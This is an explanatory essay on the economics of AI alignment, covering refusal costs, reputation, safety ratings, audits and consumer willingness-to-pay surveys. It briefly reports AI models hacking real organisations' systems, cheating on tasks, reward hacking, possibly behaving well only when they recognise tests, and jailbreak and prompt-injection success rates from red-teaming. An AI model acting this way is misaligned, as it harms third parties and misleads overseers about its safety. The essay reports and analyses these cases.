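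*RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models on 141 biology research prompts. According to its title, refusal rate "misranks" the models. A low rate might mean that a model judges requests well or that it doesn't judge them at all, so the benchmark adds 15 requests that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time.

The drawbacks of alignment can also differ between customers of the same company, depending on how they reach the model. Lipphardt and colleagues (2026) compared companies' chat websites with the interfaces they sell to developers and found that moderation was consistently stricter on the websites.

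In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, was the target in what became the best-known case of reward hacking. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that safeguards hindered the company when it tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, so it used GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Here a safeguard sent a legitimate user to a competitor, though one case can't show how often this happens.

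### How refusals fare with users

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Because the models are unnamed, a company's reputation can't sway voters. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these contests. He trained a classifier to separate ethical refusals from technical refusals, such as when the model had no access to current prices, and from answers that carried a disclaimer.

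| Type of response | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against a normal answer to the same prompt. Voters were more forgiving when the request was clearly unsafe and when the refusal was detailed and specific to it. Answers that hedged about ethics did not lose votes, but answers that hedged about the model's own limits did. Some of that loss may come from the questions themselves, since some of them, such as one about next weekend's football line-up, are hard for anyone to answer well.

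Ethical refusals made up under 3% of all responses, so even a penalty this steep would barely change a model's overall win rate. The penalty falls on a particular group of users. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, fitted a choice model to LMArena votes to estimate how refusals affect market shares. Companies with closed models gave better answers and held larger shares, but they also refused more, which let weaker open models compete for risky prompts. The analysis suggests that the stricter companies lost some business by refusing more, and that they could regain part of it if every model had to refuse the same things.

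Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured whether users continue a conversation after a refusal, which votes don't show. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Using public conversation logs from 15 models, Kireyev compared users who were refused with users who got an answer. The estimates were precise enough for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of them, a refusal cut the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

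Ignoring the kind of prompt would have exaggerated the effect of refusals. Users of one model, Koala-13b, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but once Kireyev allowed for the kind of prompt, the gap fell to 3 points, which was too small to distinguish from chance. For GPT-4, the gap fell from 17 points in the March 2023 version to 10 in the January 2024 version. These are old models, their users were mostly enthusiasts and testers, and someone who abandons one conversation may return an hour later. The study supports a real but modest effect that varies with the user.

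Developers can also make refusals less annoying. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people judged 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Giving general information without the actionable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The user's actual motive had almost no effect on their reaction.

### Whether alignment cost can be negative

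If alignment made a model more useful on balance (a "negative alignment tax"), companies would adopt it out of self-interest. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post from the alignment research company AE Studio, argues that this already happens. Its main example is RLHF, which made leading models less toxic and better at conversation. The post attributes RLHF's adoption by all the top labs more to competition than to worry about catastrophe. GPT-4 was safer and far more useful after such training than the raw version. The post also cites Anthropic's 2022 RLHF research, in which the training hurt small models on many standard tests but helped larger ones on questions asked without examples.

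The post's other main example is o1, OpenAI's first series of models that reason step by step before answering. These models did four times better on a difficult test of resistance to misuse. AE Studio attributes the improvement to rewarding each step of the reasoning, although a commenter pointed out that OpenAI had not confirmed doing this.

Most of the critics in the comments object to the comparison. GPT-4's later training taught it both to answer questions and to refuse dangerous ones, and learning to answer questions could by itself explain why it became more useful. One commenter argued that training a model to be helpful, without rewarding harmlessness, would not reduce its capability and would probably increase it. On this view, the fair comparison is between a fully aligned model and one trained only to help.

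The same commenter distinguished the cost of creating an aligned model from the drawbacks of running it. RLHF may improve a model enough to justify the training cost, but each refusal still denies the user something they asked for, and an agent that weighs the ethics of an action as well as its effectiveness takes slightly longer to act. Another critic argued that alignment work that improves a model still has an opportunity cost if the same budget would have improved it more in some other way.

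AE Studio accepted that many methods could serve either safety or usefulness. It hoped for techniques in which the two come from the same mechanism and can't be separated, but called the idea "fairly speculative" and agreed that some trade-offs would remain.

The critics seem right that refusals make a product worse, and AE Studio seems right about much of the rest of alignment. InstructGPT shows a large gain over a raw model, while the Chatbot Arena votes show a loss from refusals. Even if alignment helps sales overall, a company that wanted only sales could keep the training that makes its model helpful and loosen the refusals.

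### Who benefits

Sorting the properties by who gains from them gives a better idea of which ones a market will supply.

| Property | Benefit to the buyer | Benefit to other people |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Large | Depends on the instructions |
| Admitting uncertainty | Large if the buyer can't check the answer | Some, if they rely on the answer |
| Doing the task without cheating | Large | Some, as for the team whose file the agent deleted |
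| Resisting hidden instructions from attackers | Large | Large where the buyer holds their data |
| Refusing help with weapons | None for most, and a cost to some researchers | Potentially very large |
| Refusing harmless requests | Negative | None |

Resistance to prompt injection could be a good selling point. In these attacks, someone hides commands in a web page or email that an agent will read. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan's attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. That difference matters to a company that lets an agent read its email. Google led this test but trailed OpenAI and Anthropic on cheating, so a buyer looking for an aligned model may have to decide which kind of alignment the job needs.

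Safeguards against weapons are much harder to sell, since they mostly protect people other than the customer. In Gray Swan's test of attempts to get help with chemical weapons, a single attempt got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 1.4% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% of the time. Developers can do the most for legitimate researchers, without endangering anyone else, by cutting refusals that protect nobody. This requires a model or filter that can tell dangerous requests from ones that only look dangerous.

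## Whether buyers can tell an aligned product from one that only claims to be

A firm that would pay an extra $100 per job for an honest agent still has to know which agent is honest. Economists classify product qualities by when a buyer can judge them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated search attributes, which a buyer can check before paying, from experience attributes, which become clear in use. Three years later Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence attributes, which stay hidden even after use. Car repairs are an example, since an owner whose car runs well afterwards still can't tell whether it needed the new part.

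An assistant's tone is close to a search attribute, a quality buyers can judge before they buy, because anyone can try a free version and find out within minutes whether it is curt or preachy. Reliability takes longer to judge. If one assistant gets 5% of tasks wrong and another 8%, a user would need to give each about 540 tasks to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. At ten tasks a day for each, that takes nearly eight weeks, and the user has to notice every mistake.

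Rare behaviour is even harder for buyers to detect. If an assistant does something seriously harmful in one conversation in 10,000, a person who has ten conversations a day for a year has a 31% chance of encountering it. A bank whose chatbot handles a million conversations a month would encounter it about 100 times a month. The same property can therefore be an experience attribute for a large business and a credence attribute for someone at home. Neither can see how the model would respond to a terrorist.

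Developers may not know whether their own products are aligned either. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic listed as a limitation of its analysis that its models might recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could mislead both its developers and the customers who read the test results.

### How hidden quality disappears

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how good products can disappear from a market when sellers know their quality and buyers don't. His example was used cars, but the argument also applies to AI assistants. Suppose three kinds of assistant are on sale in equal numbers. A careful one is worth $30 a month to a buyer and costs $24 to provide, a middling one is worth $20 and costs $17, and a careless one is worth $10 and costs $8.

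Buyers can't tell the three assistants apart, so they will pay only the average value, $20 a month. At that price the careful maker loses $4 a month on every customer and stops selling. Buyers realise that the best product has gone and lower their offer to $15, the average value of the other two. The middling maker now loses $2 a month on every customer and stops selling too. Only the careless assistant, the least valuable of the three, remains, at no more than $10. It is worth $2 more than it costs to provide, whereas the careful one would have been worth $6 more.

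An AI company would probably stay in the market, but it could quietly drop testing or monitoring that customers never see. It would have reason to keep work that improves visible results, such as training a model to follow instructions. Safeguards against weapons-related misuse would sell poorly even if buyers could verify them. Akerlof's argument applies to precautions that buyers want for themselves but can't check, such as those that keep a coding agent from leaving subtle security holes in their software.

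### What a reputation is worth

The main reply to Akerlof is that companies sell more than once. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981 that a firm will keep a promise about quality if customers pay enough above cost to make their future business worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. Carl Shapiro added in 1983 that this premium is the return on an earlier investment, because a new firm has to sell good products at the price of poor ones until buyers learn the difference.

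If a firm earns a trust premium of $2 per user a month and discounts future money at 1% a month, the premium is worth $2 / 0.01 = $200 per user today. If breaking its promise for one month saves the firm $1 per user but risks the $200, cheating is profitable only if the chance of exposure is below 1/200, or 0.5%. On these numbers, a fairly weak inspection system would be enough to keep the firm honest.

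This calculation assumes that exposure comes promptly, that it permanently destroys the whole premium, and that users would otherwise have stayed forever. If 5% of users leave every month anyway, the premium is worth only $2 / (0.01 + 0.05), about $33, and cheating is profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below 3%.

Late discovery weakens the argument more. A delay hardly matters if the firm cheats for a single month, since a $200 loss three years away is still worth $140 today. But a firm that nobody can catch for three years saves $1 a month for 36 months, which is worth about $30 today, so cheating pays unless the chance of exposure at the end is above about 22%. Firms in a race may also care less about the distant future. At a discount rate of 5% a month, the savings are worth about $17 and the eventual loss only $7, so the firm gains by cheating even if exposure is certain. The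 most it can lose is the premium, however much harm it has done to other people.

Two lapses in 2026 surfaced late, and no customer could have noticed either by using Claude. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of security tests, which found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case among them, from January. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers the disclosure of the other lapse, which had lasted eleven months.

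Anthropic found and published these lapses itself, and under the simple reputation model customers would punish it for doing so. A company that searches less finds fewer lapses to disclose. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies the previous May, but only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A company risks losing the $200 only if users have a better alternative, and customers who wanted to leave over such an incident had few leading rivals with a cleaner record to choose from, since the same article also lists break-ins by OpenAI's and Meta's models.

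### Documents that companies write about themselves

Buyers who can't inspect a quality can still look for signals of it. In Michael Spence's 1973 work on signalling, a signal is useful only if sending it takes less money or effort for a careful company than for a careless one. Otherwise both will send it, and buyers won't be able to use it to tell them apart.

Several AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Writing one takes little effort, so on Spence's test it is a poor signal by itself. It is still useful because outsiders can compare the model's behaviour with the text, which they can't do with an advert about "values". This comparison works for ordinary behaviour that a tester can prompt, such as how a model handles a political question, but less well for behaviour that the model might hide.

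Promises about the company's own conduct are weaker, because the company can rewrite them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes how the company plans to handle the dangers of more capable models. The original 2023 version might have required Anthropic to pause development even if competitors continued. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in the third version, in February 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that Anthropic can change the new text at any time, and called it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic could withdraw the pause pledge without compensating customers who had chosen Claude in 2025 because of it.

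System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, contain more evidence and are sometimes unflattering. That makes them more believable, since a careless company has little reason to volunteer bad news. But few buyers can interpret them. David Robinson, the lead writer of the system card for OpenAI's Astra model, resigned in protest at the company's safety culture. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz described the card as full of warnings "for those with ears to hear". It may have alarmed specialists while most customers noticed only that OpenAI had published a long safety report.

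### Safety ratings and market share

Ratings condense this material into a form that buyers can use. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded each company in six areas. Each company's final score is the average of these grades on the American scale, where 4.0 is an A.

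| Company | Score | Grade, July 2026 | Previous grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

More than one organization has ranked Anthropic first. A year before this first place, it had also come top in a rating by the nonprofit SaferAI, with 35 points out of 100, according to Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025).

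The index mostly measures company conduct. Its indicators include whistleblower protections, lobbying positions and legal structure, and a smaller number of model tests. It also rewards disclosure. Answering the institute's questionnaire is one of the indicators, and the five companies that answered it took the top five places. They may be more careful than the others, or they may just have the staff to complete the questionnaire. Mistral objected in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the approach penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need.

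The three best-rated companies had roughly 85% of users between them in May 2026, but the best-rated of the three had the smallest share. Sensor Tower's count of monthly users gave ChatGPT 46% and Claude 10%, and Gemini's 662 million users would be about 28%.

There are too few companies to settle which pattern matters. If grades and market shares were unrelated, three companies would still rank in the same order on both one time in six. With nine companies, the rank correlation would need to be about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement, to rule out luck by the usual standard. Even that wouldn't show that safety attracted the users. ChatGPT had a long head start, Google owns Android, and three of the low-rated companies are Chinese, with a home market where ChatGPT and Claude are not officially on sale. A company with a lot of money can also afford both a large safety team and a better model.

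Changes over time are a little more informative. Anthropic's grade has stayed at C+ since July 2025, but Claude's share of monthly users rose from 3% to 10% between December 2025 and May 2026. An unchanged grade can't explain that growth unless many more people heard about it. ChatGPT's share fell over the same months, and OpenAI's grade fell too, but the lower grade was published in July 2026, after the share had fallen.

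### An audit that agrees and disagrees

An outside audit should be harder to fake than a company's own report. In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low, up from "very low" in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

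An independent group's agreement that the risk was low is weaker evidence of Claude's alignment than a buyer who saw only that headline would probably think. If a model is safe largely because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, the finding may not hold for the next model, and it gives a customer little reason to prefer this one to an equally limited rival.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the published review still contains criticism, which suggests that the veto did little harm here. But buyers can't know how many unfavourable audits a company with such a right might suppress.

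METR had much more access for two further assessments in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The public saw less of the evidence this time. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative because it could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate worry, but the redactions mean that buyers who had hoped to check Anthropic's judgement have to trust METR's instead.

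### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 prominent signatories at the launch, and more than 1,000 people had signed soon afterwards. They ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible.

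Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, set out the center's three charges. The first is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as an advantage. This charge has good support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's share prospectus and concluded that recursive self-improvement was its core business plan.

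The second charge, that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, is true but doesn't set the company apart, since the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned similar pledges. The third charge, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills, is more disputed. In the October reply reprinted by thezvi, Dario Amodei maintained that Anthropic had argued for California's advanced AI law, SB 53, to be stronger than the version that passed. But Anthropic had also shared a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

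Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked about the statement. Amodei came closest to answering it the next day, when trading opened. He promised to pace the training and release of models for "as long as is necessary" to be confident of their safety, WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* reported. In October he had defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility and argued that Anthropic can raise the industry's standards only if it is at the frontier. Anthropic's shares rose on their first day of trading.

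The experts who rank a company first for safety and those who call it unsafe are sometimes the same people. The signatories include the chair and the president of the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, who sat on the panel for the institute's index. The two judgements are compatible, because a C+ can be the highest grade and still be too low for the work. Buyers choosing between assistants need the ranking, but it can't settle whether any company should be building these systems, which depends on an absolute standard.

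The statement also concerns company conduct. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) noted that it was an accusation about the company's stance and involved no technical test of its models. Claude had the lowest cheating rate on the center's own CheatBench, so a customer who wants an agent that works honestly could accept every charge in the statement and still sensibly buy Claude.

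The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* also argues that Anthropic enjoys a "halo effect" and that safety researchers avoid criticising it for fear of losing funding or jobs. It even calls Anthropic's leadership roughly the sole funder of the field. If this fear is widespread, buyers can infer less from the absence of criticism than they might think. METR's review and the long list of signatories suggest that the fear is far from universal.

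On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, KTVU reported. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the company's prospectus as ruling out slowing down alone, so the delay is some evidence that Anthropic will give up more for safety than it told investors. The delay passes Spence's test better than a written policy does, because a company that cared only about sales would be reluctant to give rivals six weeks. But OpenAI had also recently paused training of its most advanced models, as its spokesperson pointed out in Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). To tell the two companies apart by their delays, a buyer would have to know how much each had given up, and only the companies have a good idea of that.

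## What people say they want and would pay for

Even if buyers could tell which assistant was more careful, they would have to value carefulness enough to pay for it or put up with a clumsier product. Choice experiments can estimate how much people would give up for a feature like that.

### How a choice experiment prices a feature

Respondents see two or three products side by side that differ in a few features, such as monthly price and whether they show adverts. They pick the one they would buy, then choose again several times with new combinations of features. Varying price and the other features independently lets the researcher separate their effects.

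The researcher then fits the logit model to all the choices at once. A computer searches for the set of coefficients, one for price and one for each feature, that makes the choices people actually made most probable. The coefficients are in units of appeal, which mean little by themselves. Dividing one by the other turns them into money:

willingness to pay = −(feature coefficient) / (price coefficient)

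The minus sign is there because a higher price lowers a product's appeal, so the price coefficient is negative.

Suppose two plans differ only in that one never shows adverts, and 60% of people choose that one. In the logit model, the difference in appeal is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(60/40), or about 0.4. Suppose also that 27% choose the more expensive plan when two plans differ only by $10 a month in price. That difference is ln(27/73), or about −1, which is −0.1 per dollar. Having no adverts is therefore worth 0.4 / 0.1 = $4 a month, meaning that respondents would split evenly between the two plans if the advert-free one cost $4 more.

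Estimated willingness to pay depends as much on how sensitive respondents are to price as on how much they value the feature. If they were half as sensitive to price, the same 60% would have implied $8.

### What 1,999 users would pay for privacy

Jennifer Zou applied this method to AI assistants in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. In June 2026 she surveyed 1,999 US adults who had used an assistant in the past month. She recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Zou works for Profound, which sells companies tools for tracking how their brands appear in AI answers, so her employer has a business interest in how people use assistants but no obvious interest in which assistant they trust.

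People on Prolific are not typical, so Zou weighted their answers to match the age and education of American AI users, which she estimated from census data and Pew's figures on who uses AI. Weighting them to match all adults would have been a mistake, because older and less educated people use AI less. That weighting would have lowered the share who mainly use ChatGPT from 58% to 52%.

Weighting Zou's sample by age and education can't correct for respondents being unusually enthusiastic. A quarter of the ChatGPT users in the sample said they paid for it themselves. In a16z's August data, 4.5% of US consumers had a personal subscription, which would be about 9% of users if half of adults use an assistant. The two sources count differently, but Zou's respondents were probably much keener customers than average, or wrongly remembered paying.

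Each respondent chose six times between two hypothetical plans and could reject both. The plans varied in price and in three ways of handling conversations. Zou tied each choice to a task the respondent actually used AI for, so some choices involved more sensitive material than others.

| Feature | Average value per month | Non-sensitive tasks | Highly sensitive tasks | Main reason for choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
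| No human review of conversations | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 | 29% |
| No sponsored content in answers | $6.46 | About the same | About the same | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 | 16% |
| Lower price | | | | 38% |

Respondents would pay nearly four times as much to keep human reviewers out of their conversations as to keep those conversations out of a model's training data. Among the most concerned users, the amounts rose to more than $15 for avoiding human review and almost $7 for avoiding training. *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies* (Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg, 2026) also found little resistance to training. Participants were more willing to join a research study if it would use their data to train or personalise a model. A company that advertises that it doesn't train on conversations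 may be promoting the privacy feature that people value least.

The order of the three features is more believable than the dollar amounts. An extra dollar a month cut a plan's chance of being chosen by only about one percentage point, which is a very weak response to price. If paying real money made people twice as sensitive to price but no less worried about reviewers, the $11.20 would fall to $5.60. Zou also left the "neither" answers out of the estimates, so the values describe people who would take some plan, and many users of free assistants may not want any paid plan.

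The descriptions also stated each feature as a fact. In a real market, customers can't verify how a company handles their data, even after buying the product, and a customer who half believes a privacy promise will pay less for it than one who is certain.

Zou mainly put a price on how a company treats its customers' data, which is the company's conduct rather than the model's behaviour. Two plans could handle data identically even if one assistant flattered its users and the other told them the truth. Sponsored answers come closest to model behaviour because they affect what the model tells people. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI had announced in January that it would bring adverts to ChatGPT's free and cheapest versions, so respondents also had a real case to consider.

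### Whether use creates trust

Zou also asked respondents to rank assistants by how much they trusted them. Among the 592 who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% put Claude higher. Claude ranked above Gemini by 66% to 34%, and ChatGPT ranked above Gemini by 60% to 40%. This is the best survey evidence for Anthropic's claim to a reputation that rivals lack. But only 7% of users relied mainly on Claude, compared with 58% for ChatGPT.

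Of the people who used Claude, 76% placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of those who had heard of it but didn't use it. The equivalent figures for ChatGPT were 78% and 54%, so Claude's wider gap comes from lower trust among non-users. Zou concludes that challengers like Claude have to earn trust through use, while ChatGPT and Gemini inherit some from their famous makers.

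The alternative is that people who already trust Claude choose it. About 79% of respondents had heard of Claude and 34% had used it in the past month, so users made up roughly 43% of those who knew of it. Even if using Claude never changed anyone's mind, Zou's figures would be the same if 58% of the people who initially trusted Claude had become users, compared with 23% of those who didn't. That difference is plausible for a product that most people have to seek out. People who tried Claude and came to distrust it may also have stopped using it, which would raise average trust among the remaining users.

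Both explanations probably contribute, and Zou acknowledges that a single survey can't separate them. An experiment could, by giving a random group free access to Claude for a month and comparing their trust with that of a similar group without it. If use creates trust, Anthropic could win customers with free trials, but if trust comes first, it would have to improve its reputation among people who have never used Claude.

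Trust may also do more to bring people into the market than to raise the price they would pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI agents. Those with more trust in AI were more likely to name a monthly payment above zero, but among people who did, trust had no clear relation to the amount. The study measured trust in AI generally, so it can't show what a company gains when customers trust its product more than a rival's.

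### What people ask for in their own words

A choice experiment covers only the features the researcher thought to include. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) instead analyses open-ended answers from PRISM, a 2023 survey in which 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote a few sentences instructing an AI model how to behave. One researcher sorted the answers into categories, and an answer could fall into several.

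Truthfulness was by far the most common request, at 49%, followed by being helpful and friendly (23%), usefulness (22%), politeness (22%) and keeping people from harm (21%). Only 2% asked for privacy. More than 80% of Zou's respondents said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, so the level of concern people report seems to depend heavily on whether the survey raises the subject. The PRISM question was also about how an AI should behave, which may not have made people think of its maker's data policy. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also warn that people may not mention things they want but take for granted.

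A second researcher sorted a tenth of the answers and agreed only moderately with the first, so the percentages are rough. But truthfulness has such a large lead that their disagreements are unlikely to account for it.

A company could therefore reasonably expect truthfulness to appeal to more people than any other value. Satisfying those people is harder because they disagree about what truthfulness means. Some asked for expert consensus and reliable sources, others wanted every side so they could judge for themselves, and fewer wanted unpopular truths they thought others would censor. In one PRISM conversation, a user asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda.

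Respondents disagreed more openly about safeguards. About 11% brought up rules on what an AI may say. Of those, 65% wanted such rules, 23% opposed them and the rest had mixed feelings. Requests to prevent harm concerned both users and strangers, and ranged from warnings before upsetting material to "Don't help terrorists". People evidently consider effects on others when they describe a good AI, though the question didn't require them to pay to prevent harm.

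The PRISM answers are three years old, but when *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the participants in September 2025, 92% agreed that their original statement still reflected what they wanted.

This follow-up also measured roughly what users would pay for alignment with their own preferences. Kirk and colleagues trained one version of a small Llama model on the preferences of all the PRISM participants together, and another that also adapted to each individual. Participants talked to four models without knowing which was which: these two, the ordinary Llama model, and a version with a written description of the user in its instructions. They then stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, up to $10.

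Compared with the ordinary model, people bid 43 cents a week more (about $1.86 a month) for the individually adapted model and 33 cents a week more for the model trained on everyone's preferences. The 10-cent difference was too small to rule out chance after correction for multiple tests, so tailoring a model to each person may add little to training it on a varied group.

Participants bid using a method designed to encourage honesty. A computer draws a random price, and the participant buys at that price only if their bid is at least as high. Bidding less than the product is worth to them can therefore only make them miss a good deal. But the method works fully only if the purchase is real, and in PRISM-X it was hypothetical. The preferred models' answers were also longer and more flattering, both of which raised ratings, so part of the 43 cents may be unrelated to the wishes participants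 had written down.

### Why people say they chose an assistant

Values are less prominent when people explain choices they have already made. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people in late 2025, mostly through Reddit and professional networks, and asked them to rate nine possible reasons for adopting each assistant from 1 to 5.

ChatGPT's users rated its interface design highest, at 4.06, while DeepSeek's users rated word of mouth highest, at 4.02. The 45 Claude users rated its fit with their work at 3.84, the quality of its answers at 3.80 and word of mouth at 3.71, but the group is too small to rank scores this close. Only Grok's users gave their highest rating to something like a value, its content policy, at 3.69, and there were just 26 of them.

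None of the nine reasons that respondents could choose from mentioned the maker's ethics or safety record, so the survey can't show that these don't matter. It shows that Claude's users had practical reasons for picking it, as did many of the business customers in Kahn's reporting.

The complaints are more revealing because people wrote them in their own words. The most common was invented facts, in 22% of 170 answers, followed by refusals or heavy filtering, in 15%. Only 3% complained about flattery. These users mostly wanted alignment that helped them directly, and a good number thought they already had too much of the kind that protects others.

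Awan and colleagues also asked paying users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 20% of ChatGPT's 69 paying users said they would switch to a competitor, as did four of Claude's 18 (22%). There is no sign here of greater loyalty to Claude, though the sample is too small to rule it out.

### The missing price of honesty and safety

There seems to be no published choice experiment that directly measures what people would pay for an assistant's honesty, its safeguards against misuse or its maker's ethics. Such an experiment might ask people to choose between an assistant that admits when it is unsure and one that always gives an answer, or between assistants from a company that outside experts grade C+ and a company they grade F. Without such an experiment, the evidence has to come from related features.

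The closest test of whether people value AI features that benefit others is *Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price for Explainable, But Not for Green AI* (König, Wurster and Siewert, 2021), a choice experiment on personal AI assistants. People valued an assistant that could explain itself, but small costs cancelled that advantage. They hardly cared about energy efficiency, which mostly benefits other people. König and colleagues concluded that consumer demand was unlikely to produce such systems and that regulation would be needed. The study predates ChatGPT, so its respondents had less experience of what an assistant could do, but the result fits the distinction between alignment that helps the buyer and alignment that helps everyone else.

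Health care has more evidence. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 choice experiments covering 30 uses of AI. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the 30, and privacy was the least important in eight. But members of the public in Denmark and Singapore cared most about responsibility, and American patients considering an app to screen for a heart condition cared most about governance. Patients apparently can put ethical features first when choosing something that could harm them, but they usually don't.

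*Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health*, an experiment in the review, measured what participants would pay for features of a Chinese health chatbot. They would pay 9.9 yuan, about $1.40, for answers that were fully accurate instead of 60% accurate, but only 0.8 yuan for a chatbot that didn't collect background information, an amount too small to distinguish from zero. More than half of the 9.9 yuan was for the first improvement in accuracy, from 60% to 70%, so participants may have been responding more to the idea of better accuracy than to the specific percentages.

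Accuracy is also only a partial measure of honesty, because a very capable model can be accurate most of the time and still present guesses as fact, while a weaker one can be wrong often but acknowledge it.

Two larger experiments could fill some of the gap. In *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, Lee and Yang (2026) registered a plan to ask about 5,000 US adults to choose between assistants from public and private providers, which would show whether people care who runs the service. In *How Much Are AI Chatbots Worth to Students?*, Benedetti and Blasco (2026) planned to estimate the monetary value that 2,310 students in six European countries place on accuracy and privacy. Neither registry entry lists results, and neither design includes a model's honesty or safeguards.

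### Why stated values run ahead of behaviour

Survey respondents can say they would pay $11 a month for privacy without having to cancel another subscription to afford it. They also see every feature described, whereas a person signing up for an assistant may never read its data policy.

People's wish to look good can make surveys understate or overstate demand. Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026), in *Demand for Conversational AI*, ran a choice experiment with 1,989 Americans on uses ranging from office work to romance. Participants expected others to be more interested in AI companionship than they said they were themselves, which suggests that embarrassment hid some of the real demand. By contrast, saying they want honest and safe AI makes people look good, so surveys about those qualities are more likely to overstate demand.

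Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which choice experiments correctly predicted more than 93% of choices. But none of the health AI studies in their review compared participants' answers with what they later did, and the method may work less well for qualities people have never had to buy than for familiar decisions.

Privacy has the longest record of people saying one thing and doing another, which researchers call the privacy paradox. In a 2017 experiment by Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker, students readily gave away their friends' email addresses for free pizza, including students who said they cared about privacy. Similarly, more than 80% of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. Even if everyone who had paid was concerned, more than three-quarters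 of the concerned respondents had never paid.

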